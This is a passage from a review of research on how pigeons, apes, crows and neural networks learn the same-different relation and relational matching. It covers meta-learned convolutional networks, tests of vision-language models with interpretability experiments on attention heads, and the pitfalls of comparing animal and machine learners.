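A network can learn a general rule through more pretraining, but two experiments suggest that a better training procedure can replace some of that pretraining.

Lepori and colleagues took transformers with random weights and trained them on pictures in which each shape appeared in only two colours. Ordinary training gave 76.5% accuracy on new pictures. The researchers then tried adding two further training goals. One required the network to keep shape and colour in separate halves of its internal representations. The other required its attention heads to attend within objects in early layers and between objects in later ones. Either goal raised accuracy to about 94%. On the harder task with two pairs, the transformers stayed near chance with either goal alone and reached 94.1% with both, though only 77.4% for new combinations of shape and colour. A network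 can thus fail because it represents objects badly or because it compares them badly, and the harder task exposes both faults. In these experiments, however, the researchers specified the kind of solution the network should find.

Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, gave no such hint. They went back to the convolutional networks of 2018, with two, four or six convolutional layers and no pretraining. They trained these networks on SVRT problem 1 and the nine sets of pictures that Puebla and Bowers had made, treating each of the ten as a separate small task.

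Ordinary training reduces the error on the pictures that the network has just seen. Any feature that helps with these pictures will do, including the angles of a particular polygon. *Meta-learning* rewards something else, which is how well practice on some pictures prepares the network for others. Gupta and colleagues used a version called MAML, which works in rounds called episodes. Each episode uses one kind of picture, for instance arrows:

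1. The program makes a copy of the network and lets it practise on four to ten labelled pictures of arrows, half of them "same".
2. It tests the practised copy on three other pictures of arrows.
3. It discards the copy and adjusts the weights of the original network so that, after the same practice, the copy would have done better on the three test pictures.

The practice in the first step is one small correction:

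practised weights = starting weights − 0.01 × slope of the error on the practice pictures

Ordinary training uses the slope of the error, which is how fast the error rises as each weight increases, to reduce the network's current error. Meta-learning reduces the error that the network makes on new pictures after practising on others. A feature that suits only the practice pictures does not help with the new ones, but comparing the two items does.

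The researchers ran 1,000 episodes for each kind of picture. For the ordinary networks, they pooled all the practice and test pictures into one training set, so both groups of networks learned from the same pictures.

With ordinary training, networks of all three depths stayed almost exactly at chance, even on new pictures of the kinds they had trained on, except that the two-layer network scored 99% on scrambled shapes and 80% on lines. With meta-learning, the six-layer network was almost perfect on all ten kinds of picture, and this result held across ten sets of random starting weights. The two-layer network was still at chance on most kinds.

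Gupta and colleagues then repeated Puebla and Bowers's test, training the six-layer network on nine kinds of image and testing it on the tenth. It scored about 95% or more on all kinds except arrows, lines and scrambled shapes. Lines were again the hardest, but the network still scored consistently above chance on them. ResNets with 50 and 152 layers had scored at chance on lines, despite pretraining on more than a million photographs.

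The comparison with the ResNets is less well controlled than the one with ordinary training. In an episode, the network trains on a few labelled pictures before it answers. If the researchers kept this form for the tenth kind, their network had a few labelled examples of that kind to train on, which the ResNets did not. All ten kinds also consist of simple drawn shapes, so the test shows transfer from nine kinds of drawing to a tenth. This is a smaller step than the CLIP transformer's transfer from squiggles to three-dimensional objects.

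The pictures were identical in both conditions, so the training method must explain why the six-layer network failed in one and succeeded in the other. The six-layer networks in the 2018 experiments could therefore represent sameness, but ordinary training did not find the weights. Neither method taught the two-layer network most of the kinds, so its design was the obstacle. In other experiments, such as those with the transformer that learned to compare colours, the training data were at fault. A change in one factor can also make up for a weakness in another. A transformer that fails when trained from random weights succeeds after pretraining on more pictures, or with the right additional training goals on the same pictures.

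### Sameness without filters or attention

Tong and Pehlevan studied the effect of training method further in a network with no filters or attention, whose single hidden layer receives all the pixels at once. Again they varied only its richness, meaning how much training changes that layer, by adjusting the scale of the network's output and the learning rate together.

On squares of random pixels like those of 2018, the richer networks needed far fewer training patterns to transfer to new ones. The richest remained perfect as the pictures grew larger, while the others got worse. This result may differ from the finding that networks fail on large pictures because Tong and Pehlevan placed each pattern in one cell of a grid, which made the task easier. A picture three cells wide has nine cells, which two patterns can occupy in only 36 ways, compared with thousands when the patterns can lie anywhere.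 That is few enough for the network to learn a separate comparison for every pair of cells.

Tong and Pehlevan also used pentominoes, shapes made of five joined squares. Two pentominoes counted as the same even if one was rotated. Gülçehre and Bengio introduced this task in 2016 to show that this type of network needs training in a planned order, because theirs did not get above chance without it. Tong and Pehlevan's network learned the task without a planned order once training was rich enough, and it transferred to new shapes. The earlier network may therefore have failed because of its training settings.

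Tong and Pehlevan's last task was closer to ordinary seeing. The network received two different photographs, drawn from 100 classes of things such as animals and vehicles, and had to report whether they belonged to the same class. The test photographs came from classes absent from training. Two photographs of different cats would count as "same", so the network had to relate perceptual categories rather than match pixels. They supplied it with features from a convolutional network already trained on ImageNet. Richer training again helped, but only up to a point, and the richest network did worst. They suggest that it had overfitted, adapting too closely to the limited number of training photographs. A training method that finds the rule in simple patterns can therefore go back to memorising when the pictures are varied and the examples few.

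## Matching one relation to another

Most of the networks described so far judged one pair at a time, as Katz and Wright's pigeons did. In a harder test, *relational matching-to-sample*, the learner sees a sample pair and must pick the option that shares its relation but none of its items. If the sample is AA and the options are BB and CD, the correct choice is BB. If the sample is AB, CD is correct and EE is wrong.

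In ordinary matching-to-sample, the correct option looks like the sample, so a learner can succeed by picking the option that most resembles it. This doesn't work when the sample is AA and the options are BB and CD, because the options are equally unlike the sample. The learner has to judge whether the two items in the sample are the same, judge each option in the same way, and then compare its judgements.

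That last comparison has the same form as the cat-and-car pairs on which pooling fails, so the learner has to judge sameness twice, once within each pair and once between the pairs. Geiger and colleagues' network did this with little extra training, but only after they had chained the steps together by hand.

Memorising every display is not realistic in relational matching. Eight pictures make 64 pairs for a same-different task, but 16,800 displays for relational matching. A "same" sample can use any of the 8 pictures, the matching option any of the other 7, and the wrong option any of the 6 × 5 ordered pairs of the rest. Since the correct option can be on either side, that makes 3,360 displays. The same method gives another 13,440 for "different" samples.

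### Apes, monkeys and birds

Premack argued in *The codes of man and beasts* (1983) that judging relations between relations takes an abstract code, whereas a code made of images is enough for finding objects in space. Language training had improved chimpanzees' analogies but not their search for objects. Premack thought that training could not give an animal the abstract code, only help a species that already had one to use it. His chimpanzee Sarah, who had learned to use symbols as words, could match relations and complete analogies between geometric shapes. Chimpanzees without such training could match an apple to an apple but not a pair of apples to a pair of bottles.

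Thompson, Rattermann and Oden (2001), in *Perception and Judgment of Abstract Same-Different Relations by Monkeys, Apes and Children*, describe four infant chimpanzees that learned to match a lock with a lock and a cup with a cup, and immediately extended this to objects that looked nothing like either. Despite extensive training, they never learned to match pairs by relation. Yet they noticed the relation. After handling one pair, such as two identical shoes, they spent less time handling a new pair if it showed the same relation. Macaques failed to match pairs and gave no sign of noticing the relation in tests of this kind.

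Thompson, Rattermann and Oden concluded that a symbol lets a chimpanzee use a relation it already perceives. If AA and BB both remind the animal of the same token, it only has to match one token to another, which is ordinary matching.

The symbol does not have to belong to a language. Thompson, Oden and Boysen (1997), in *Language-naive chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) judge relations between relations*, tested three chimpanzees that had used number tokens but had no language training. The animals earned food whichever pair they chose, so the test could not teach them the answer, and they matched relations as well as Sarah did. Christie and Gentner (2014) add that chimpanzees with symbolic training have passed in as few as 32 trials.

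Later studies suggest that animals may not need even tokens. The Association for Psychological Science's *Monkeys Might Be More Logical Than We Think* describes an experiment in which Joël Fagot and Roger Thompson gave the task to 29 baboons and concluded that animals can grasp such analogies without language. *Same/Different Concept Learning by Capuchin Monkeys in Matching-to-Sample Tasks* (Truppa, Piano Mortari and colleagues, 2011) reports tests of five capuchins that gave the first evidence of relational matching in a New World monkey.

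Reports on pigeons conflict. Christie and Gentner list them among the animals that fail, but Cook and Wasserman (2007), in *Learning and transfer of relational matching-to-sample by pigeons*, had already reported success. How much such success shows depends on the displays, because a pigeon that matches large arrays may be matching how varied their items are.

Two hooded crows provide more detailed evidence from birds. In *Crows Spontaneously Exhibit Analogical Reasoning* (2015), Smirnova, Zorina and colleagues first trained them on ordinary matching, with cards that varied in colour, shape and number of items. They then put two shapes on each card. Each trial used a tray with a sample card between two cups. An option card covered each cup, and the crow uncovered one to look for mealworms.

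Each session had 36 identity trials, in which one option repeated the sample's size, shapes or colours, and 12 relational trials, in which neither option repeated an item from the sample. Only the correct cup held worms on identity trials, but both did on relational trials, for the same reason that the chimpanzees earned food for either answer. The experimenters tested the crows on size, then shape, then colour, for eight sessions each.

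The crows matched relations from the start. Across the first session of each kind, one crow was right on 27 of the 36 relational trials and the other on 29. Over all the sessions they scored 69% and 75%, with chance at 50%, and they did not improve with practice. They had therefore carried the skill over from ordinary matching. *Analogical reasoning in amazons*, by Obozova, Smirnova and colleagues, reports the same spontaneous matching in Amazon parrots.

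Dymond and Stewart (2016), in *Relational and Analogical Reasoning in Comparative Cognition*, list weaknesses in the crow experiment. One is that the crows may have heard or smelled the live worms, which could have raised their scores on identity trials but not on relational ones, where there were worms under both cards. Vonk, who has studied relational matching in apes, raises a more serious objection. On the colour trials, each card showed either one colour or two, so a crow could match one single-colour card with another without treating the two shapes as separate things. *Spontaneous relational and object similarity in wild bumblebees* similarly concludes that variety alone can explain success on matching tasks in general.

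A crow that follows the one-colour rule ignores which colour it sees, so it is not relying on resemblance between items. But it may have learned something narrower than "these two are the same". Dymond and Stewart suggest a control in which the sample shows two different shapes of the same colour. They add that even perfect relational matching would fall short of human analogy, which extends to relations people cannot see. A child who hears that Mr X is taller than Mr Y can say who is shorter without having seen either.

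### Setting objects against relations

In the standard task, a learner that attends only to objects must guess. Psychologists who study children often include a tempting wrong answer that shows the sample's objects in a different relation, which makes the task more revealing. Young children and apes tend to pick that answer. People gradually come to prefer the matching relation as they grow up, a change psychologists call the *relational shift*.

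In October 2026, Minegishi and colleagues tested vision-language models on this version without training them on the task or hinting that a relation mattered. Earlier researchers had usually trained a network on relational matching before testing it, as Lepori and colleagues did with their transformers. *Visual Reasoning in Object-Centric Deep Neural Networks* (2024) used 196,000 training pictures. *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (2024) tested models without such training, but its prompt listed the steps: identify the features of each pair, work out the relations, and find the pair that shares them.

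On each trial, the model sees two sample pictures and reads that each is an "XXX", or some other meaningless word. It then sees two more pictures, A and B, and must say which is also an XXX. Suppose the samples are a row of blue circles and a row of red triangles, each sized small, large, small. The *relational match* is a row of green squares also sized small, large, small. The *object match* reuses a blue circle and red triangles from the samples, but their sizes break the pattern.

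Every picture in the main experiment has a row of three objects, each red, blue or green and small, medium or large. The colours follow one of five patterns: all alike (AAA), last one different (AAB), middle one different (ABA), first one different (ABB) or all different (ABC). The sizes follow one of the same five, so there are 25 possible relations. There are 27 possible sequences of colours and 27 of sizes, and the researchers used all 27 × 27 = 729 combinations.

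Variety alone is not enough to solve the trials in which the two options differ only in the order of a pattern, because AAB, ABA and ABB have the same entropy, 0.92 bits. Variety could help on trials where one option is AAA or ABC.

Minegishi and colleagues score a model by the percentage of trials on which it picks the relational match, and they treat this score as a measure of preference, not accuracy. A nonsense word has no correct meaning, so a model that takes XXX to mean blue circles and red triangles has not made an error of perception or logic. The relational reading is better supported, though, because the two samples share a pattern but no objects. A score of 50% means that the model has no consistent preference, and a score well below 50% means that it prefers the objects. The crows' scores of 69% and 75% don't measure this preference, because neither option on their relational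 trials reused an object from the sample.

Some models tend to answer "A" whatever the pictures show. To cancel this bias, the researchers ran every trial twice with the options swapped. They also varied the nonsense word.

The researchers found another possible flaw in their own design. The sample and the relational match each contain one kind of shape, whereas the object match mixes shapes, so a model might pick the more uniform picture without noticing the pattern of colours and sizes. They rebuilt the object match from a single shape and retested six models, and no score changed by more than two points. Five of the six had scored almost 100% on the original pictures and the sixth had scored 89%, so the control provides little evidence about models in the middle of the range.

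### What shifts the choice

The table shows some of the models. In the first condition the model had to answer at once, and in the second it was prompted to think step by step. The number after an open model's name is its size in billions of weights, except for the two smallest Gemma models, E2B and E4B.

| Model | Relational choice, immediate answer | Relational choice, step by step |
|---|---|---|
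| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.5% | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32.2% | 83.4% |
| Gemma-4 31B | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4 E4B | 74.3% | 97.9% |
| Gemma-4 E2B | 26.3% | 83.6% |
| InternVL3 38B | 100% | 98.8% |
| InternVL3 14B | 54.1% | 90.6% |
| InternVL3 8B | 28.9% | 51.7% |
| InternVL3 1B | 50.1% | 48.5% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 89.3% | 85.3% |
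| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 50.0% | 49.5% |

The largest commercial models always chose the relation, while the smaller GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 leaned towards the objects. With step-by-step reasoning, both smaller models leaned towards the relation instead. In the reasoning that the researchers inspected, the models described the pattern that the two samples shared and then looked for it in the options. But reasoning slightly lowered the scores of two mid-sized Qwen models and left the smallest models at chance.

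Haiku's overall score of 42.5% combines very different results on different kinds of trial. Haiku chose the relation 99% of the time when only the sizes varied, and 63% when only the colours varied. Those trials are a small part of the set, so by subtraction Haiku must have chosen the relation on only about a third of the trials in which both varied. It could evidently pick up a single pattern, but it usually chose the objects when it had to track two.

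Larger open models chose the relation more often. Across all fourteen, the rank correlation between size and relational choice was 0.78, where 1 would mean that every larger model scored higher. The rise was not smooth for InternVL3: its two smallest versions had no preference, the 8B version preferred the objects, and the 38B version always chose the relation.

Minegishi and colleagues compare this progression with the relational shift in children. The resemblance is loose, because a child is one learner changing over time, whereas models of different sizes are separate learners, each trained to completion. Better evidence for the comparison is that the small models that prefer objects can already process the pictures well enough to show a consistent preference, as young children can.

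The models also tended to choose the relation more often when each picture had more objects. The researchers tested from two to twenty objects per picture, with 50 trials at each number. Over that range, InternVL3 14B went from choosing the relation 10% of the time to 83%, and Gemma-4 E4B from 53% to 80%. GPT-5.4-mini was near chance with two objects, chose the relation only 23% of the time with three, and reached 67% with twenty. Wasserman's pigeons also did better with many icons than with few. In the models, the repeated pattern probably becomes more conspicuous as each object becomes less so.

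Visual noise, by contrast, lowered the scores. Minegishi and colleagues slightly changed the colour and size of every object at random, so that two "red" objects were no longer exactly the same red. Under the strongest noise, Gemma-4 26B fell from about 100% to 92%, and the smaller E4B from 75% to 50%. Part of the drop may reflect difficulty telling colours apart rather than difficulty with relations. The noise was meant to leave each object's colour category intact, but at the two strongest settings the colours became visibly ambiguous, and a model must be able to tell red from orange to follow a pattern of colours. Noise in size also lowered the scores, and it is cleaner evidence because it never changed which objects were small, medium or large.

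Photographs give a similar result. Shin, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Relations Break*, asked GPT-5.1 how objects in photographs relate to one another. A moderate blur lowered its accuracy from 74% to 62% on multiple-choice questions about visible arrangement, and from 95% to 92% on questions about actions and interactions. Turning photographs by 90 degrees lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy from 90% to 59% on one set of questions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 91% to 53%. Shin and colleagues argue that people mentally turn the picture back, but turning a photograph changes what lies to the left of what in the image, so some answers counted as errors may be correct for the picture as shown. None of these tests included comparison questions without a relation, so they cannot show that a drop in picture quality lowers accuracy more on relations than on anything else.

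### Matching by number

The three largest commercial models had no room to improve on colour and size, so the researchers tried a different relation, *numerical equality*. In these trials, the samples share only the number of objects. For example, if the samples are three red squares and three blue triangles, the relational match is three green circles and the object match is five red squares.

Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the relation 99% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 93% and GPT-5.4 82.5%. Gemma-4 26B, which had scored 99.7% on colour and size, fell to 57%. Within each open family, the larger model still did better, with InternVL3 rising from 25.8% at 8B to 98.4% at 38B.

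GPT-5.4's score of 82.5% could mean that it sometimes prefers the matching squares or that it sometimes miscounts, and the test does not distinguish between these explanations. The drop shows that a perfect score on patterns of colour and size does not guarantee a general preference for relations. All the commercial models in the study already have successors. Several of the tested models scored 100% on the original trials, so only harder relations, such as number, could show whether the newer models have improved.

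### Grouping by object, then by relation

Minegishi and colleagues then looked inside the open models to see how they make this choice. At each layer, they took the list of numbers that the model held at the end of each of the four pictures and measured how similar the lists were for each of the six pairs of pictures. If a layer groups pictures by relation, the relational match should be similar to both samples, and all the other pairs should be dissimilar. If it groups them by objects, the object match should be similar to both samples instead. They scored every layer by how closely its six similarities correlated with each of these ideal patterns.

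In the smallest Qwen model, which had no preference, every layer grouped the pictures by their objects. The early layers of the 4B and 9B versions did the same, but grouping by relation overtook grouping by object about 45% of the way through the 4B model and 30% of the way through the 9B model, and stayed ahead. Lepori and colleagues found the same order in the transformers they examined. A model that chooses the relation therefore still represents the objects, but it does so first and then reorganises the pictures.

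The contrast between the two scores comes partly from the measure itself. Each ideal pattern marks as similar two pairs that the other marks as dissimilar, so the two patterns correlate at −0.5, and a layer that fits one perfectly must fit the other badly. The crossover from one to the other is still informative, because the measure does not determine which comes first.

With more objects per picture, the internal lead of relational grouping over object grouping increased clearly in five of the six models examined. The link was weak in InternVL3 14B, although its choices had changed the most as the number of objects rose. Its shift from 10% to 83% must have had a cause that this measure largely fails to capture. With noise, the lead in Gemma-4 E4B shrank from 0.24 to 0.15, with an uncertainty of about 0.06, while its relational choices on the same trials fell from 78% to 69%.

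### Patching and removing attention heads

The lists of numbers could be similar without the model using them, so the researchers intervened. They ran each trial on Gemma-4 26B twice, once with the relational match as picture A and once with it as picture B. In a step called *patching*, they then copied the output of a single attention head from the second run into the first, at the position where the model gives its answer, and measured how much the model's preference for A over B changed. If the preference for A drops, the head had been supporting the relational match, and if it rises, the head had been supporting the object match.

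Most heads made almost no difference. Two stood out, one in layer 28 of 30 that supported the relation and one in layer 12 that supported the objects. Patching the first lowered the log-odds of the relational answer by 1.02, which cut the odds to about 36% of their previous value. In five other models from three families, the strongest relational head was always in the second half of the network.

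The researchers removed heads by setting their output to zero. Gemma-4 26B chose the relation on all 60 test judgements when intact, on 87% without its strongest relational head, and on 50% without its three strongest. This suggests that the model needs these heads for its immediate answers, but the researchers did not report removing three arbitrary heads on the same trials, so the effect may not be specific to these heads.

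They did make that comparison on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. In both Gemma-4 26B and 31B, removing the three relational heads lowered the proportion of correctly coloured cells more than removing three random heads did. The heads therefore contribute to more than the matching task the researchers used to find them.

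Minegishi and colleagues describe two competing circuits, one for objects and one for relations, with the stronger deciding the answer. The removal test fits this only in part. If the object circuit had been favouring the other answer, removing the relational heads should have let it decide the answer and brought the score well below 50%. Instead, the model lost its preference. The strongest relational head also lies almost at the end of the network. In the patching test, a head there that only passes on an earlier decision would have the same effect as one that detects the relation. There is good evidence that certain late heads carry the relational answer, but weaker evidence that they work out the relation themselves.

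*How Do VLMs Fail?* (Gupta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also points to the late layers, using a different task. The researchers asked a small Qwen model questions about photographs, such as what piece of furniture stands to the right of the white refrigerator, and blocked particular routes through the network at each layer. They tied failures on questions that chain several relations to attention in the late layers, where the answer draws directly on the relevant objects. When the model got such questions wrong, its answer depended more on the object's part of the picture than when it got them right. It had found the object but relied on it too heavily, which resembles choosing an object match.

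### Reasoning in words and symbols

When Minegishi and colleagues removed the three relational heads from Gemma-4 26B, the model lost its preference for the relation, but only when it had to answer at once. When the damaged model could reason step by step, it again chose the relation on 100% of trials. The researchers conclude that written reasoning reaches the answer by a separate route through language, and they leave open how that route works.

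Reasoning may help models in the way that a token for "same" helped chimpanzees. Thompson, Rattermann and Oden argued that such a token lets an animal match a relation as it would match an object. Similarly, a model that has written "small, large, small" about both samples only has to find the option that it would describe with the same words. This conjecture does not explain why reasoning failed to help the smallest models, unless they describe the pictures badly.

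Other researchers have looked for something like a token inside networks that do not write out intermediate steps. One candidate is the signal for ABA and ABB patterns that Li and Webb found in their transformers. In *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025), Rim Assouel, Declan Campbell, Yoshua Bengio and Taylor Webb reported related findings for vision-language models. According to Minegishi and colleagues' summary, these models develop mechanisms that bind visual input to concept slots, which are placeholders that different contents can fill.

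Relational matching requires representations that do not depend on particular items, and both lines of work concern such representations. Li and Webb swapped internal states between ABA and ABB in their transformers. A similar swap in Gemma-4 26B, for example between ABA and AAB, would help to show whether the model's late heads represent the pattern or only pass on the choice between A and B.

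## Does the pigeon comparison work as a test of neural networks?

Few researchers look inside a network as closely as Minegishi and colleagues did, and nobody can look that closely inside a pigeon. Most comparisons between the two therefore rest on scores. The reasoning runs from the pigeon's scores to how the pigeon learns, and from there to how a network learns. It has four premises:

1. Pigeons learn perceptual and arbitrary categories readily and relational categories with difficulty.
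2. The reason is that pigeons generalise by resemblance to exemplars.
3. A network that shows the same split generalises in the same way.
4. A network that passes a transfer test on a relational category has the relational rule.

If all four were true, an experimenter could find out how a network generalises by training it on the three kinds of category and seeing which it fails to learn.

### What is hard for a pigeon, and why

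Pigeons have trouble with relational categories, but how much depends on the set size and the display. Birds that began with eight photographs did not transfer "same" to new ones, while birds that began with 1,024 transferred fully from the start. Rane, Kirkman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a similar 2008 result with matching-to-sample. The experimenters varied only the number of pictures, from 24 to 768, and the pigeons memorised associations with the small set but used a rule with the large ones. The test items matter too. Colombo and Scarf compare pigeons and monkeys that transferred matching to a new colour and a new shape, but neither species transferred it to two new shapes.

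Part of the apparent gap between perceptual and relational categories exists because researchers judge them by different standards. They count partial transfer as success with cats and cars but as inconclusive with "same" and "different". "Readily" also overstates how easily pigeons learn arbitrary categories, since Wasserman's pigeons learned randomly grouped photographs only slowly.

Resemblance to exemplars explains many of the failures, such as the altered symmetrical patterns that Huber's pigeons misjudged, but it does not easily explain full transfer after training on 256 photographs. Weak selective attention, the ability to attend to one property and ignore the rest, may also make a relation hard to learn. The review *Categorization* interprets pigeons' equal speed on rule-based and information-integration tasks as a sign of this weakness. A bird with weak selective attention might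 be able to compare two pictures and still take a long time to discover that comparing them is rewarded with grain.

Pigeons' difficulty with relational categories may not have a single cause. In *Systematic Analysis of Pigeons' Discrimination of Pixelated Stimuli*, Delius and Delius (2019) found that when pigeons had to recognise small patterns of pixels, many interacting factors controlled their choices, and these factors differed from bird to bird. They suggest that neural networks are the best way to model this behaviour. If so, the comparison uses the less well understood of the two learners to draw conclusions about the other.

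### The same split in networks

Stabinger and colleagues proposed in 2020 that the three kinds of category from animal research are useful for judging deep learning. They sorted published results under the three headings and asked whether the headings matched what networks did well and badly. They did not train networks on any of the pigeons' tasks.

Networks excelled at naming the objects in photographs, which served as the test of perceptual categories. The evidence for arbitrary categories was only indirect. For example, some units in CLIP respond to pictures of spiders, to the written word "spider" and to Spider-Man. A direct test would be to teach a network something new about one member of a category and check whether it carries over to the others, as Wasserman's group did with pigeons.

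For relational categories, Stabinger and colleagues reviewed four kinds of task and left out questions in words, which mix relations with language:

- **Matrix puzzles**, in which the learner picks the picture that completes a grid. On one large set, the best network scored 63% and an ordinary convolutional network 33%. A network that saw only the eight possible answers, and not the puzzle, still scored 22%, compared with 12.5% for guessing.
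- **The SVRT problems**, with their closed curves.
- **Chessboards** that Stabinger had drawn with a colleague. Networks had to judge whether two boards had pawns in identical positions, or whether the pawns on one board were symmetrical. Symmetry was easier. On identity, one network stayed at chance whenever the camera angle varied.
- **Squares of random pixels**, from Ricci and colleagues.

They concluded that relational categories were harder than other kinds of category for the networks of the time, and that networks would need some form of attention to learn them efficiently. They also found a flaw in every set of pictures they reviewed. Several sets gave the network items that were already separated, which removes much of the difficulty.

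Their figures give accuracy on each SVRT problem, which also lets us check whether a split shows how a learner generalises. The table averages accuracy separately over the eleven problems that involve sameness and the twelve that do not. The averages are approximate because some network scores were read off published graphs.

| Learner | Sameness problems | Other problems | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
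| Small convolutional networks, 1 million pictures | 67% | 97% | 30 points |
| ResNet-50, 100 pictures | 63% | 90% | 27 points |
| ResNet-50, 1,000 pictures | 79% | 99% | 20 points |
| ResNet-50, 28,000 pictures | 99% | 100% | 1 point |
| People, about six pictures | 89% | 98% | 9 points |

The same network design shows a large split or almost none, depending on how many pictures it trains on. People show a small split too, although Stabinger and colleagues saw no clear difference in the human results. Adults certainly have the rule for "same". A split can therefore come from too little training or from harder problems, and is not by itself evidence of exemplar-based generalisation. The absence of a split doesn't rule out exemplar-based generalisation either, because all of these scores come from pictures of the same kind as the training pictures.

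Tong and Pehlevan give a further reason for doubt, because their network could learn a general solution or fail to, depending on how much training changed its hidden layer. They used three signs of a general solution. The network develops hidden units that represent sameness or difference, needs few different training items, and stays equally accurate when details irrelevant to sameness change, such as the length of the lists that represent the items. An experimenter can measure the last two from scores alone. Both are more informative than a split, because an exemplar learner should do badly on them.

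Later results have made much of the 2020 conclusion out of date. In 2023, a CLIP transformer trained on squiggles transferred "same" to photographs almost perfectly, and the largest commercial models of 2026 reliably chose the relation over the objects when only colour and size were involved. Transformers' lead over convolutional networks supports the idea that attention helps, but it is not necessary, because Gupta and colleagues taught sameness to a six-layer convolutional network without attention. The criticism of the pictures has held up better. Stabinger and colleagues suspected that ResNet-50's success on SVRT came from weaknesses in the problems, and Puebla and Bowers later found that such networks did poorly on several other kinds of picture. The complaint about separated items also applies to the test by Minegishi and colleagues, where each option is a separate picture with its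 objects in a neat row.

### What a pass proves

Rane and colleagues describe a 1967 study in which chimpanzees learned matching-to-sample to better than 90% accuracy. Control tests showed that the animals had memorised 17 separate associations between a display and a choice instead of learning to match. Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s, was responding to small movements that his owner made without knowing it. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) uses the horse as a warning to researchers who test AI systems.

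The squares of random pixels contain a cue of this sort. Stabinger and colleagues point out that nobody had matched the number of black pixels in the "different" pairs. If each square is three pixels by three and each pixel is equally likely to be black or white, two different squares have the same number of black pixels only about 18% of the time. A learner that just counts black pixels therefore gets every "same" pair right and 82% of the "different" pairs, or 91% overall, without comparing the patterns. The networks of 2018 often failed even with this cue available, so it cannot explain their failures. Variety was a similar cue in the displays of sixteen icons.

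Showing that a cue could solve a task does not prove that a learner uses it. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* describes a ResNet-50 that learned to tell closed outlines from open ones. It was right on 99.95% of new pictures, against 88% for people, but fell to about chance when the experimenters changed the width or colour of the lines. They then trained a second network that could only use evidence from windows 33 pixels wide, too small to follow an outline all the way round. It still reached almost 90%, because a short line with a loose end usually meant an open outline. But the ResNet-50 also did well on pictures that hid this cue, where the restricted network failed, so it must have relied on something else.

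The standard remedy is to remove the possible cues one at a time. Rane and colleagues give the example of Brannon and Terrace, who tested whether macaques could judge the number of items in a picture. More items usually means more ink, so the researchers kept the total area constant. But the items then got smaller as their number rose, which was a new cue, so the researchers also varied the sizes, and in the end they used seven sets of pictures. Rane and colleagues also recommend Morgan's Canon, the rule that a psychologist should not credit an animal with a higher ability if a lower one explains the behaviour.

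The canon is harder to apply to networks, because what is simple for one learner may not be simple for another. Memorising 6,400 pictures would be a remarkable feat for a pigeon, but networks without pretraining memorised that many and still failed to learn sameness. A network's good score on trained pictures is therefore very weak evidence that it has learned a rule. Rane and colleagues suggest calling a behaviour "functional" when it meets the outward criteria for an ability but the mechanism is unknown. A model could have functional sameness, and for many practical purposes that would be enough, but a user could not infer from it how the model will behave on pictures unlike those in the test.

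### Unequal conditions

A learner can also fail for reasons unrelated to the ability under test. Voudouris and colleagues describe early studies in which dogs seemed unable to keep track of a hidden object. The experimenters had moved the object in a container, and the dogs were following the container. Pigeons and networks face such different conditions that either could fail for a similar reason.

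The amount of training is hard to compare because a pigeon pecks twenty times and gets a good look at each picture in a trial, while each presentation to a network is one calculation followed by one small correction. Katz and Wright's pigeons needed 3,000 to 4,000 trials to learn their first eight pictures. Tartaglini and colleagues showed their networks 6,400 pictures 70 times each, or 448,000 presentations. They call both their network designs extremely inefficient compared with infants under a year old, who can generalise "same" from fewer than ten examples.

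Earlier experience matters more than the number of trials. An adult pigeon has used its eyes all its life, while a network with random weights starts with no visual experience. *Five points to check* makes this objection to comparisons with people, and argues that people who had to learn to see from scratch might also find sameness harder than position. Pretraining narrows the gap but can give the network a different advantage. CLIP, for example, learned from captions, which pigeons do not.

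A vision-language model is also given the question in words, while a pigeon has to work out from food rewards that there is a task and what it is. Castro and Wasserman found that many human adults fail under the pigeon's conditions when shown two icons at a time. Minegishi and colleagues came closer to these conditions by using a nonsense word and never naming the relation, although their prompts still stated that both samples had the same name.

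A fair comparison also has to account for differences in eyesight. Tartaglini and colleagues used pictures 224 pixels wide, with objects 64 pixels wide, so a transformer with 16-pixel patches received each object as roughly four patches by four. The original squiggles had lines one pixel thick and were very hard to see at that size, so the researchers thickened the lines to three pixels. Pigeons, by contrast, could see flicker and distortion on monitors that the experimenters could not. The choice of pictures can also favour one side. When researchers cropped photographs to the smallest piece that people could still recognise, cropping a little further reduced people's accuracy by 71 points and a computer's by only 14, which seemed to show that machines lacked something in human vision. *Five points to check* reports that when a network's own performance determined the crops, its accuracy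 fell by 99 points.

The last difference is whether the test items are new. An experimenter knows every picture that a pigeon has seen in the chamber. Nobody outside the company that made it can check this for a commercial model trained on much of the web. Its training data may include the SVRT pictures, published since 2011, and papers that give the answers. Generating fresh pictures by computer, as Minegishi and colleagues did, rules out memory for the exact pictures, but rows of red circles and blue triangles, or patterns such as small, large, small, would still be familiar. For such a model, test items can be new only in their arrangement, which is a weaker condition than the one Katz and Wright set for pigeons.

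*Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning* (Qiu and Leong, 2026) shows that the choice of task can affect whether children or a neural network look better at learning categories. Qiu and Leong taught made-up categories to 24 children aged five to seven and to a convolutional network, using the same pairs of pictures and the same number of labels. When shape defined the category, the pictures were easy to compare and only one of the six pairs had a label, the children scored 100% and the network 53%. When size defined the category and the pictures were hard to compare, the children scored between 48% and 62% and the network 100%. The training was not quite equal, because the network was also told whether each unlabelled pair was "same" or "different", while the children only heard "Look at these!"

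### A test for one network

A better test would look for the errors that each way of learning predicts. Suppose an experimenter trains a network on pairs of photographs of household objects. In a "same" pair, one photograph appears twice. Half of the "different" pairs show two unrelated objects, and the other half show an object beside a slightly altered copy, such as a mug and the same mug with a chip in its rim. The experimenter then tests the network, without further training, on 100 pairs of each of four types:

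- **Trained pairs.**
- **New items of the same kind**, which are photographs of other household objects.
- **New items of another kind**, such as abstract line drawings. All the drawings contain the same amount of ink.
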